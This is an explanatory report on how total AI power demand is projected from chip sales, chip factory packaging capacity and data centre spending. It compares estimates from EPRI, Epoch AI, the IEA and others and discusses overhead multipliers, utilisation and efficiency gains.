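# Projecting the growth of total AI power demand from chip production and data centre spending

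## What total AI power demand is and how its growth is stated

Total AI power demand is the electrical power needed worldwide by AI chips and by the servers, networks and cooling equipment around them in data centres. AI chips are the specialised processors that run artificial intelligence systems. Several recent estimates put the growth of total demand at roughly 1.5x to 2x a year, where 1.5x means 50% growth and 2x means a doubling. Power demand has grown faster for the largest single training runs, in which a developer builds one new model on a large cluster of chips. It has risen by about 2.2x a year since 2018, according to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025).

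That white paper, from August 2025, is the main document to compare projections of total AI power based on different kinds of evidence. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, wrote it under contract for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the US power industry. The first half projects how much power a single training run will need by 2030, and the second half projects the total. Starting from an assumed 10 gigawatts (GW) worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States, the paper makes four projections to 2030: one from the computing power of chips in service, one from how fast factories could raise chip output, and two from the spending of the largest technology companies. The annual growth rates it lists for them are 64%, 70%, 40% and 5%. A good part of this spread arises because the four rates don't all describe the same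 quantity.

The range of 1.5x to 2x a year spans several estimates, which differ in method and partly in what they measure. No major forecaster publishes the range as its own finding. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 update from the International Energy Agency (IEA), found that electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, which is near the bottom of the range. EPRI's 64% and 70% fall in the middle, as do projections by RAND, a US research organisation, of 68 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites the RAND projections and gives a figure of 21 GW for 2025, which together imply growth of about 1.8x a year to 2027 and up to about 1.7x a year to 2030. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives the estimate at the top of the range, writing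 that data centre power requirements have roughly doubled every year.

The doubling is the weakest of these figures as evidence about total demand, because Ostrovsky infers it from the growth of training runs and not from a count of all AI chips. Other estimates fall below the range. For example, the IEA expects electricity use in AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 1.25x a year.

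### What the total counts

The total covers training, the experiments that come before it, and inference, which means running a finished model for users or other software. It includes everything that runs on AI chips, not only frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most computing capacity (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller makers of language models, models for images, biology or robotics, and recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Adding up only what the five largest developers disclose would therefore miss more than half of the total.

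Total AI power demand excludes ordinary data centre work, such as websites, file storage and company databases, which runs on conventional servers. This was still most of what data centres did in 2024, when AI used about 15% of their electricity, according to two estimates that EPRI reports. The distinction matters for growth rates because electricity use in all data centres grew by 17% in 2025, about a third of the rate the IEA gives for AI-focused ones. A forecast for "data centres" can easily be mistaken for a forecast for AI.

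The boundary between AI and other computing is not exact. EPRI points out that some AI chips do scientific computing, and that some AI inference runs on ordinary processors, which a count of AI chips leaves out. Forecasters also measure different things. Epoch AI counts chips and then adds the equipment that supports them. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) tracks "accelerated servers", the machines that hold AI chips, and counts cooling separately. It projects 30% annual growth in these servers' electricity use, against 9% for conventional servers. The agency's 2026 update gives growth for whole AI-focused data centres. These quantities should move together over time, but their levels are not interchangeable.

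### From the chip to the building

An estimate that begins with chips must convert their rated power into the power drawn at the electricity meter. Rated chip power, also called thermal design power, is strictly the amount of heat that a chip's cooling system must be able to remove. A chip can briefly draw more than this, but forecasters use the rating as a proxy for the most power it can sustain under heavy load.

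The Nvidia H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, is rated at 700 watts (W). It usually comes in a server with seven others, plus ordinary processors, networking parts and fans. EPRI gives the maximum draw of such a server as 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 W per H100. Switches between servers, cooling for the building and losses in power equipment raise this to around 1,500 W. This matches xAI's data centre in Memphis, which had a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts when it held 100,000 H100s, or 1,500 W per chip.

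The overhead multiplier is the ratio of a data centre's total power to the rated power of its AI chips. Dividing 1,500 by 700 gives a multiplier of 2.1. For the GB200, a newer Nvidia system, Epoch AI calculates a multiplier of 2.44 from three separate ratios.

| Layer | Ratio to the layer above | Watts added per watt of chip | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | – | 1.00 | 41% |
| Rest of the server | 1.53 | 0.53 | 22% |
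| Other computing equipment, such as switches | 1.14 | 0.21 | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and power losses | 1.40 | 0.70 | 29% |

So well under half of the power entering such a building reaches the chips. The last of the three ratios is probably the least certain. It is a form of power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power of the whole facility divided by the power of its computing equipment. EPRI uses 1.1 to 1.3 for modern AI data centres. Epoch AI's 1.4 is higher partly because it is for a building at full load, whereas PUE is normally an average over the year. With a PUE of 1.2 and the other two ratios unchanged, the multiplier falls from 2.44 to about 2.1. Cooling alone can change the multiplier, since air-cooled and water-cooled chillers differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two.

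The multiplier is best treated as a range of about 2 to 2.5. Epoch AI used 2.5 to estimate that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW; a multiplier of 2.1 would have given about 25 GW. An error in the multiplier changes estimated demand by the same proportion every year, so it doesn't affect the growth factor. It would distort the growth factor only if the true multiplier were changing over time, for instance because new buildings cool their chips more efficiently than old ones.

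### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

The figures so far are mostly for power capacity, which is the most power that a set of chips or a data centre can draw at once, in gigawatts (GW). Grid planners need this number because wires and power stations must be built for the peak. Energy agencies more often report the electricity consumed over a year, in terawatt-hours (TWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so a steady draw of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year. US data centres consumed 176 TWh in 2023, which EPRI converts to an average draw of about 20 GW.

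Average draw is lower than capacity because chips sit idle some of the time and rarely run at their rated power even when busy. The Uptime Institute, a research and certification body for the data centre industry, reports an estimate by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, that servers with AI chips do useful work 75% to 85% of the time. The rest of the time they idle at about 20% of their maximum rating. A server that was busy 80% of the time and drew its full rating whenever busy would average 84% of that rating. Busy servers seldom draw their full rating, so the real average must be lower. The Uptime Institute (2026) thinks utilisation is probably closer to 70% than to 100%, even for training, and adds that 70% may be too high, given the spare capacity at many cloud companies.

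EPRI uses the same 70% to convert average power draw into capacity. Data centres worldwide drew 47 GW on average in 2024. AI's 15% share of that is about 7 GW, and dividing by 0.7 gives roughly 10 GW of capacity. This is close to RAND's separate estimate of 10.7 GW at the start of 2025.

Converting capacity to energy can also mislead because capacity estimates usually describe one moment, often the end of a year, while energy is summed over the whole year. Two analysts who agree on every fact about the chips can therefore publish different energy figures. Suppose capacity doubled smoothly during a year, from 15 GW to 30 GW. Multiplying the year-end figure by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 263 TWh. But average capacity over the year was only about 22 GW, and at 70% utilisation the chips would have used about 133 TWh, half as much.

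Converting between capacity and energy affects growth factors less than levels. If utilisation stays constant and growth is steady, capacity and energy multiply by the same number each year. Neither condition is guaranteed, which is a reason to report the quantities separately. The data file for the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) does this, with separate figures for installed capacity, PUE, load factor (average draw as a share of capacity) and consumption.

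### Stock and flow

AI power demand depends on the installed base, which is the stock of all AI chips in service at a given time. Much of the evidence about that demand (chip sales, factory output, yearly spending) concerns the flow of chips added each year, which can grow at a very different rate from the stock.

If an installed base starts at 10 GW and companies add 10 GW every year, it grows to 20 GW, then 30, then 40. Its annual growth factor falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1.33. If additions instead grow by a constant percentage each year, the installed base's growth rate eventually approaches that percentage. Retiring old chips slows the growth of the installed base in either case.

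This explains most of the spread in EPRI's four growth rates. The 40% and 5% are growth rates of spending, which pays for additions to capacity. If the installed base grew by 40% a year, 10 GW would become 54 GW by 2030, and at 5% it would become about 13 GW. The paper projects 100 GW and 60 GW. Its main text says that capacity will grow at the same 40% as spending, but according to a footnote this is too low in the short run, because one year's spending at the 2025 level could pay for about as much capacity as already existed. The last column below gives the constant growth factor that would take 10 GW to each 2030 figure in five years.

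| Evidence | Growth rate listed by EPRI | AI capacity worldwide, 2030 | Implied growth of the installed base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in computing power of installed chips | 64% | 120 GW | 1.64x a year |
| Rapid increase in chip production | 70% | 140 GW | 1.70x a year |
| Spending keeps growing at its 2025 rate | 40% | 100 GW | 1.58x a year |
| Bloomberg Intelligence spending forecast | 5% | 60 GW | 1.43x a year |

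On the same basis, the four projections range from 1.43x to 1.70x a year, so they differ much less than their original figures did. However, all four assume the same starting point of 10 GW, and the spending projections are sensitive to that assumption. If 20 GW were already in place, the additions behind the lowest projection would produce growth of under 1.3x a year.

Another mismatch arises when the stock or the flow is measured in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed AI computing power tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed was 2.7 times that of 2024. Its later estimate, from October 2026, is that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Electrical power grows more slowly than computing power because each generation of chips does more work per watt, an improvement that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts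 at roughly 40% a year. Dividing by 1.4 turns 2.5x growth in computing power into about 1.8x in electrical power, and the tripling of 2025 into about 2.1x, slightly above the usual range.

### What the range means over five years

Over five years, growth of 1.5x a year multiplies demand by 7.6, while growth of 2x a year multiplies it by 32. Starting from 30 GW at the end of 2025, demand would reach about 230 GW at the end of 2030 at the lower rate and 960 GW at the higher rate. For comparison, New York State's peak demand is about 31 GW, and EPRI puts the capacity of all US power stations at around 1,300 GW.

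Few forecasters who describe recent growth as a doubling extend that rate to the end of the decade. Ostrovsky writes that US AI data centres could reach 100 GW by then if the trend continues. If the United States has half of the world's AI capacity, as EPRI assumes, the worldwide total would be 200 GW. Reaching that from 30 GW would take growth of just under 1.5x a year. EPRI warns that its projections are not robust evidence about the later part of the decade, because they depend on investment continuing to grow quickly.

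At the upper rate, most of the new capacity would be added near the end of the period. Growth of 2x a year would add 480 GW of AI capacity in 2030 alone, sixteen times everything installed by the end of 2025, while growth of 1.5x a year would add about 76 GW that year.

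## Counting the chips already delivered

The most direct evidence about total AI power demand comes from the chips that manufacturers have already sold. The estimate of 30 GW at the end of 2025 is based on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database launched in January 2026 that covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese makers Huawei and Cambricon. The calculation multiplies the estimated number of chips sold of each type by that type's rated power, then by 2.5 to account for everything else in the data centre. Estimating the number sold is by far the hardest step, because chip makers seldom publish unit sales.

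### From revenue to chip counts

Nvidia's chips account for about two thirds of the rated power in the database. The company reports its revenue from data centre computing hardware every quarter, and the total for the fiscal year to January 2025 was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using executives' remarks on earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated average price to estimate the number sold. For example, it estimates that sales of the B300, then Nvidia's newest chip, were about $23 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which at $43,000 each is 541,000 chips.

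Prices are the weak point of this estimate because reported purchase prices for an H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000, depending on the year, the customer and whether the price included part of a server. Nvidia also sells some complete servers, so a little of its "computing" revenue pays for other components, and treating all of it as chip revenue would overstate the number of chips. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to account for this.

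In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. The revenue model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so it slightly overestimates Hopper shipments and underestimates Blackwell shipments by about 15%. Substituting Huang's numbers would raise the world total by a bit under 1 GW, a small error for a method that starts from company accounts.

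Estimating the number of Google's chips, called TPUs, takes more steps. Google buys them from Broadcom, a chip designer that handles their production, and neither company publishes volumes. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, about 65% from custom processors and the rest from networking parts. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of this to Google. To estimate the price of each TPU, it adds up the cost of silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then applies Broadcom's profit margin of around 60%, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500. This method gives a price of about $12,000 for the TPU v7, the newest model in the 2025 data. Outside estimates for that chip range from $8,000 to $13,000.

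The evidence for the other makers' counts varies. AMD said that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, so its chip count can be estimated from revenue, as Nvidia's is. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts' estimates, which differ widely. It puts the 2025 number at about 800,000 chips, while the US Commerce Department put it at 200,000. Cambricon publishes unit sales in its annual report, but it is small.

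Indirect estimates of chip deployments can be badly wrong. Epoch AI first estimated, largely from the size of two data centre campuses, that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that the number was 1.4 million. The original estimate was 1.8 times the disclosed number, but correcting it lowers the world total by only about 1.4 GW.

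### From chip counts to 30 GW

The B300 is rated at 1,400 W, so 541,000 of them need 757 MW. Multiplying by 2.5 gives 1.9 GW of data centre capacity for one quarter's sales of one chip. Epoch AI did this for every chip and quarter from the start of 2022. It had only partial data for the last quarter of 2025, so it extended the sales of Nvidia, Google and AMD at their average growth rate since early 2024. The total was about 30 GW.

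Later data support that figure. An Epoch AI analysis of chip prices includes spending on each chip for the whole fourth quarter and the lower count for Amazon. Converting that spending back into chips gives about 2.3 GW of rated power sold in the quarter and a total of roughly 32 GW by the end of the year.

The table below adds up the quarterly figures in Epoch AI's January 2026 release, after scaling Amazon's figures down to match the corrected chip count. Computing power is in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do as many 8-bit operations per second. The last row uses the later spending data and is rougher than the others.

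| Chips sold by the end of | Computing power (million H100-equivalents) | Rated chip power (GW) | Data centre capacity at 2.5x (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| December 2023 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| June 2024 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| December 2024 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 13 |
| June 2025 | 12 | 8.5 | 21 |
| September 2025 | 16 | 10.5 | 26 |
| December 2025 | 20 | 12.8 | 32 |

The series roughly matches independent industry estimates, cited by ITU, of 4.3 GW for AI data centres in 2023 and about 21 GW in 2025. The 2025 estimate is close to the table's mid-2025 figure.

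### How far off the count could be

Most of the database's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two, or roughly 1.5x in either direction. Each covers one type of chip in one quarter, and their widths vary a lot. For the B300 in the third quarter of 2025, the interval runs from 461,000 to 638,000 chips. For the TPU v7, which had barely entered production, it runs from 24,000 to 78,000.

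The total should be more certain than its parts, because some errors will cancel out and because Nvidia's intervals are among the narrowest. But an error that affects many entries in the same direction doesn't cancel out. For instance, if Epoch AI had assumed Nvidia prices that were 10% too high in every quarter, it would have counted about 10% too few Nvidia chips throughout. An error in the overhead multiplier wouldn't cancel out either, because the multiplier applies to every chip.

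The largest known gap is probably the delay between sale and use. Epoch AI tries to count chips that customers have received, whether or not they are running, and installation takes time. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which covers Epoch AI's related dataset on who uses the chips, describes an allowance for the lag between Nvidia recording a sale and OpenAI gaining access to the hardware. Based on the table, the capacity in operation at the end of 2025 would have been about 26 GW if chips took three months to start running, and about 21 GW if they took six.

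Retirements matter much less for now. The database never removes sold chips, but all the chips sold before 2024 amount to only 3.6 GW. Even if owners had scrapped all of them, the total would fall by little more than a tenth. Retirements will matter more as the very large purchases of 2024 and 2025 age. Epoch AI puts the typical life of a chip at three to six years, so some of those chips could leave service before 2030.

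Other omissions make the count too low. Epoch AI doesn't track chips from Intel, Cerebras or Groq, or Meta and Microsoft's own designs, which it thinks are probably less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Their share of electrical power could be somewhat higher if they do less computing per watt. The January release also lists about a million older Amazon chips without a power rating, so they add nothing to the total. At 200 W each, they would add 0.5 GW.

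The estimate also assumes every chip runs at its full rated power at once, so it describes capacity rather than consumption. At the 70% utilisation that EPRI assumes, 30 GW of capacity would use about 184 TWh a year.

Allowing for all this, the AI capacity running at the end of 2025 was probably between 20 and 35 GW. The range is wide mainly because installation delays and overhead are uncertain. Uncertainty in the chip counts contributes less.

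### Why the white paper started from 10 GW

EPRI's August 2025 white paper assumed 10 GW for 2025, a third of the later estimate, even though Epoch AI produced both. The paper relied partly on RAND's estimate of 10.7 GW at the start of the year. It also used an early chip count, which put the computing power of the Nvidia and Google chips sold between 2022 and mid-2024 at about 4 million H100s. At 1,500 W each, these would need 6 GW. Extending that figure to 2025 at the recent growth rate gave around 9 GW.

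Most of the difference between the 10 GW and 30 GW figures comes from their dates. If 10 GW describes the start of 2025 and 30 GW the end, the year's chip sales account for about 17 of the 20 GW between them, since the chips sold by December 2024 already come to 13 GW. The overhead multiplier explains about 2 GW more. Allowing 1,500 W per H100 is 2.1 times the chip's rating, and using that ratio lowers the 13 GW to a little over 11 GW. A delay of about six weeks between sale and operation would close the remaining gap of 1 to 1.5 GW.

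The estimate of 10 GW was sound for January 2025 but too low for August, when the paper came out. Chips sold by the end of June needed 18 GW even with the lower multiplier. For only 10 GW of that capacity to be working, the delay between selling chips and running them would have to be longer than six months.

The starting capacity affects the paper's projections for 2030 more than any dispute about growth rates. If AI capacity grows 1.64x a year from 10 GW at the start of 2025, it reaches about 120 GW at the start of 2030. The same growth rate from 30 GW at the start of 2026 gives about 217 GW.

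### Dividing computing growth by efficiency growth

Analysts more often measure growth in computing power than in electrical power, so they need a way to convert one to the other. Electrical power equals computing power divided by efficiency, where efficiency is computing per watt. The growth factors follow the same rule:

growth in power = growth in computing ÷ growth in efficiency

This is how EPRI arrived at its growth rate of 64%. The computing power of all installed Nvidia chips had been growing by 2.3x a year, which means doubling about every ten months. Dividing by efficiency growth of 1.4x gives 1.64x. (The paper's table describes the 2.3x as growth in "power requirements", but the division makes sense only if it is growth in computing.)

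The 1.4x comes from nine widely used AI chips released since 2019, whose efficiency improved by 40% a year, with a confidence interval of 30% to 60%. EPRI also cites a study by Hobbhahn and colleagues that covered 47 chips from 2010 to 2023 and found an improvement of 26% a year. The lower figure is statistically firmer because its sample is larger, but the nine chips are closer to what AI companies buy. The white paper uses the average of the two, 33%, to forecast single training runs, or more if developers switch to less precise arithmetic, but it uses 40% for total power. Using 26% instead would have raised the 1.64x estimate to 1.83x.

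Evidence from large computing sites falls at both ends of this range. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems built between 2019 and 2025 and finds that performance doubled every nine months while power needs doubled every year, which implies an efficiency gain of 1.26x a year. More recently, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months over about the same period. These rates imply an efficiency gain of about 1.43x a year.

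Several newer measurements of computing growth are available for the same calculation. The table applies both efficiency rates to each of them.

| Measurement of computing power | Stock or flow | Growth in computing | Power growth at 1.4x efficiency | Power growth at 1.26x efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed Nvidia chips, as used by EPRI | Stock | 2.3x | 1.64x | 1.83x |
| All installed AI chips, during 2025 | Stock | 3.0x | 2.1x | 2.4x |
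| Chips added in 2025 compared with 2024 | Flow | 2.7x | 1.9x | 2.1x |
| Quarterly sales, trend from 2022 to 2025 | Flow | 3.3x | 2.4x | 2.6x |
| Quarterly sales, trend since 2024 | Flow | 2.5x | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| Computing capacity, year to late 2026 | Unspecified | 2.6x | 1.9x | 2.1x |

Epoch AI published the 3.3x figure in January 2026 as the growth of total computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7x to 4.1x, but calculated it by fitting a trend to the amount sold each quarter, so it describes growth in annual additions. Sales rose about sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown much more slowly since, so an average over the whole period overstates recent growth.

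Changes in coverage also raise the 3.3x somewhat. Data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, which makes total sales jump in the first quarter of that year. Epoch AI says these makers accounted for less than 10% of production at that point and that the effect is probably minimal. But their entries in its own table add up to nearly a fifth of that quarter's computing power, even after the Amazon correction.

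The later trend of 2.5x a year avoids both problems because it begins in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of the institute's hardware research, lists this result under October 29, 2026. This trend is the best available figure for growth in annual additions, and it implies that the electrical power of the chips sold each year is growing about 1.8x to 2x annually.

The newest figure, 2.6x, comes from a November 18, 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that compares capacity for running AI agents with overall computing capacity. It is unclear from the headline whether the figure refers to the total stock of installed chips or to new sales, but it is plausible for either. If quarterly sales had kept growing at 2.5x a year from their level in the third quarter of 2025, the installed base would have been about 2.7 times as large a year later.

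### Whether 1.4x still describes the chips being sold

The quarterly data list both computing power and rated power, so they can be used to test the efficiency assumption directly. The chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 had 2.8 times the computing power and 1.9 times the rated power of those sold a year earlier. Computing power per watt had therefore improved by a factor of 1.47, slightly better than the assumed 1.4.

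That year was favourable because efficiency improves in jumps when a new generation of chips arrives, and Blackwell replaced Hopper during it. The efficiency of newly sold chips hadn't improved at all in the three preceding quarters. From the start of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, the average gain was 1.28x a year.

The other reason is US export policy. In 2024 Nvidia sold about a million H20s, a version of the Hopper chip that it had slowed down to comply with US limits on exports to China. An H20 has 15% of the computing performance of an H100 but more than half its rated power, so it lowered the average efficiency of the chips sold that year. The US government blocked its export in April 2025, and by the third quarter sales had almost stopped. Excluding the H20 from both years reduces the improvement from 1.47x to 1.36x, and the difference is a one-time gain.

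The efficiency of individual chips also gives reason for caution. EPRI calculated that Nvidia's B200, the first Blackwell chip, was 62% more efficient than the H100, using a power rating of 1,000 W and 2.27 times the H100's computing power. Epoch AI's database lists 1,200 W and about 2.53 times the computing power, which gives an improvement of 47% over two years, or 21% a year. The B300 that followed has the same 8-bit computing power as the B200 but a rating of 1,400 W, so it is less efficient by this measure. It does better in 4-bit arithmetic, which H100-equivalents don't take into account.

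Google's chips have also stopped improving in computing power per watt. The TPU v7 has about 2.5 times the computing power and rated power of the previous model, the v6e. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI puts at 2 million H100-equivalents. A year earlier it shipped nearly as many chips, but they amounted to 0.8 million H100-equivalents. If most of the 2026 shipments were v7s, the total rated power of a quarter's shipments more than doubled in a year while the number of chips hardly changed.

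An annual efficiency gain of 1.4x is clearly too high for the installed base. New chips raise its average efficiency only gradually, because the old ones keep running. During 2025 the computing power of the installed base tripled, as Epoch AI also estimates, while its rated power grew by about 2.4x, so its efficiency improved by 1.25x. Dividing the tripling by 1.4 would give power growth of 2.1x, a substantial underestimate.

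An efficiency gain of 1.4x is still reasonable for annual additions in a year when a new generation takes over. Over longer periods, or for the total stock of chips, a gain of 1.25x to 1.3x fits the sales data better. Most of the recent computing figures convert to power growth within the usual range of 1.5x to 2x if the gain is 1.4x, but to growth of 2x or more if it is 1.25x.

### What past sales imply for the next total

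By these figures, total AI power demand grew faster in 2025 than either the usual range or EPRI's projection. Growth of 1.64x would have taken the 13 GW of chips sold by the end of 2024 to 22 GW a year later, but the actual figure was 30 to 32 GW. The white paper's method was sound, but its growth figure for computing was too low and its efficiency gain was too high for a growing stock of chips.

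Growth is slowing, though, and the slowdown appears in annual additions before it appears in the total. Companies bought chips with about 3.9 GW of rated power in 2024, 3.6 times as much as in 2023 (some of that increase reflects the wider coverage). In 2025 they bought about 7.5 GW, 1.9 times as much as in 2024. The installed base is still growing faster than annual additions because so much of it is new, but its growth factor should fall towards theirs.

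If additions keep growing by 1.8x a year, the installed base will grow by about 2.1x in 2026 and 1.9x in 2027. If purchases had instead stayed at their 2025 level, the total would still have grown by 1.6x in 2026, then by less than 1.4x in 2027. The volume that companies were already buying therefore almost guaranteed the lower end of the usual range for 2026. The first case is closer to what has happened, since the 2.5x trend in computing power includes sales into the summer of 2026.

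Sales data can't show whether that trend will last. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. Even a perfect count would cover only the chips customers have already received. Deliveries for 2027 and later depend on customers' budgets and on how many chips the factories can make.

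## Projecting from chip factory capacity

Factory capacity gives some idea of chip sales several years ahead, because AI chips take months to make and the plants that make them take years to build. A forecaster who can estimate next year's factory output and the power each chip needs can work out how much AI capacity companies could add. The result is an upper limit, since customers may buy less than the factories can produce. But demand for AI chips has mostly exceeded supply since 2023, so it has also been a usable forecast.

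### From wafers to watts

An AI chip combines parts from different factories. One factory prints many copies of the processor's design on a round silicon wafer, 300 mm across, and cuts the wafer into separate dies. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures other companies' designs, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Memory makers such as SK Hynix and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that exchange data with the processor very quickly. The last step is advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one chip. TSMC's version, CoWoS, mounts them on a piece of silicon called an interposer, which also comes from a 300 mm wafer.

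Each packaging wafer has room for a known number of interposers, so packaging capacity can be converted into power:

data centre capacity added = packaging wafers × chips per wafer × rated chip power × overhead multiplier

Power demand lags chip production. Epoch AI estimates that processor dies leave the factory about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, and are packaged about 8 weeks before they ship. If installation takes another three to six months, a die made in January starts to draw power between August and November.

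### Which step has limited output

Packaging limited AI chip production in 2023 and 2024. Alex de Vries-Gao collected TSMC's remarks on packaging constraints in *Artificial intelligence*, a 2025 commentary in the journal Joule. In mid-2023, TSMC said that it could not meet all the demand for its CoWoS packaging and expected the shortage to ease towards the end of 2024. In late 2024, it said that demand still far exceeded supply.

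In 2025 memory was scarce too. According to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. AI chip designers could still get more processor dies by outbidding phone and computer companies, but little packaging capacity or HBM was going to other buyers.

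Processor wafers have since become scarce as well. In October 2025, TSMC said its wafer and packaging capacity for AI was very tight, according to a summary by VectorShift. In January 2026, its managers called TSMC's wafer supply, rather than electricity, the main bottleneck for AI, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language transcript and summary. This is hard to reconcile with a 12% share. A likely explanation is that the 12% covers two generations of manufacturing, 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre, while newer AI chips such as Google's TPU v7 need 3-nanometre manufacturing.

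TSMC's response fits that explanation. In July, on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said the company was adding three 3-nanometre factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work. He also said AI agents were raising demand for ordinary processors in AI data centres, and TSMC makes most of those processors too.

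The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may last longest. According to the IEA's 2026 update, it developed over the preceding six months and will probably persist until at least the end of 2027. Micron put the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. But much of the earlier growth in HBM output came from converting production lines that had made ordinary memory, which can't go on indefinitely. Newer AI chips also carry more memory each, so memory output has to grow faster than the number of chips. The IEA concludes that bottlenecks in chip making and energy supply have made the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely.

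Packaging capacity hasn't caught up with demand either. According to t.media, Wei said in April 2026 that demand for CoWoS was growing by about 80% a year and that TSMC was trying to triple its capacity. Wei expected supply to stay very tight because a new factory takes two to three years to build. TSMC has since raised its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, with 70% to 80% for advanced processors and 10% to 20% for packaging, testing and other items. Given those building times, the factories it starts in 2026 will add little output before 2028.

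### De Vries-Gao's estimate from packaging capacity

De Vries-Gao used packaging volumes because technology companies report electricity use for their data centres as a whole, without separating out AI. TSMC doesn't publish these volumes, but analysts broadly agree that they were about 126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. TSMC confirmed that its capacity had more than doubled.

Analysts also estimate that Nvidia took 44% of the wafers in 2023 and 48% in 2024, while AMD took 8% and then 10%. De Vries-Gao divided these wafers among chip models, then used the size of each model's interposer to calculate how many chips a wafer could yield. The last column below shows the resulting number of chips multiplied by their rated power.

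| Chips | Packaging wafers | Chips per wafer | Chips made | Rated power per chip (W) | Total rated power (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere, 2023 | 27,642 | 28 | 774,000 | 400 | 0.31 |
| Nvidia Hopper, 2023 | 27,642 | 29 | 802,000 | 700 | 0.56 |
| AMD MI200, 2023 | 10,442 | 16 | 167,000 | 500 | 0.08 |
| Nvidia Hopper, 2024 | 115,059 | 29 | 3,337,000 | 700 | 2.34 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, 2024 | 43,000 | 7 | 301,000 | 700 | 0.21 |
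| AMD MI300, 2024 | 32,774 | 12 | 393,000 | 750 | 0.29 |

The Blackwell row uses deliberately cautious figures. TSMC had trouble in 2024 with the newer form of CoWoS that these chips use, so de Vries-Gao assumed seven working chips per wafer, half of Morgan Stanley's estimate. The row also uses the lowest power rating for a Blackwell chip, though some need 1,000 W or more.

The rows add up to 3.8 GW. The remaining 43% of the wafers went mostly into custom chips such as Google's TPUs, whose size and power use were not public. De Vries-Gao assumed these chips need as much power per wafer as the others, which raises the total to 6.7 GW. The rest of the server adds another 79%, bringing the total to 12 GW.

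To estimate average draw, de Vries-Gao multiplied by a utilisation of 65% and a PUE of 1.2. All the chips packaged in 2023 and 2024 would then draw 9.4 GW on average, or 5.3 GW for Nvidia and AMD alone. Over a year, these two estimates come to 82 and 46 TWh, or 20% and 11% of the electricity all data centres used in 2024. If utilisation is between 55% and 75% and PUE is between 1.1 and 1.3, the 9.4 GW estimate could range from 7.3 to 11.7 GW.

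TSMC planned to double its CoWoS capacity again in 2025. On that basis, de Vries-Gao projected that average AI power draw could reach 23 GW by the end of the year, nearly half of the 2024 average for all data centres. TSMC's monthly capacity did roughly double, from 35,000–40,000 wafers at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, according to Epoch AI's figures.

Dividing the 23 GW of average draw by the 65% utilisation gives 35 GW of capacity, which can be compared with the 30 to 32 GW counted from chip sales. The same conversion gives 14.5 GW for the end of 2024, against 13 GW from sales. The two methods agree to within 20% in both years, even though one starts from wafers and the other mostly from company revenue.

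That agreement is partly luck, because De Vries-Gao's 6.7 GW of rated chip power is well above the 5 GW in Epoch AI's sales data for the same two years, but a lower overhead multiplier (about 2.15, compared with 2.5) offsets most of the difference. The excess probably comes from the custom chips. Nvidia's rows in the table total 3.4 GW, and if Nvidia had two thirds of the market by power, as it does in the sales data, the total for all chips would be 5.1 GW.

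### Why power and chip counts grow at different rates

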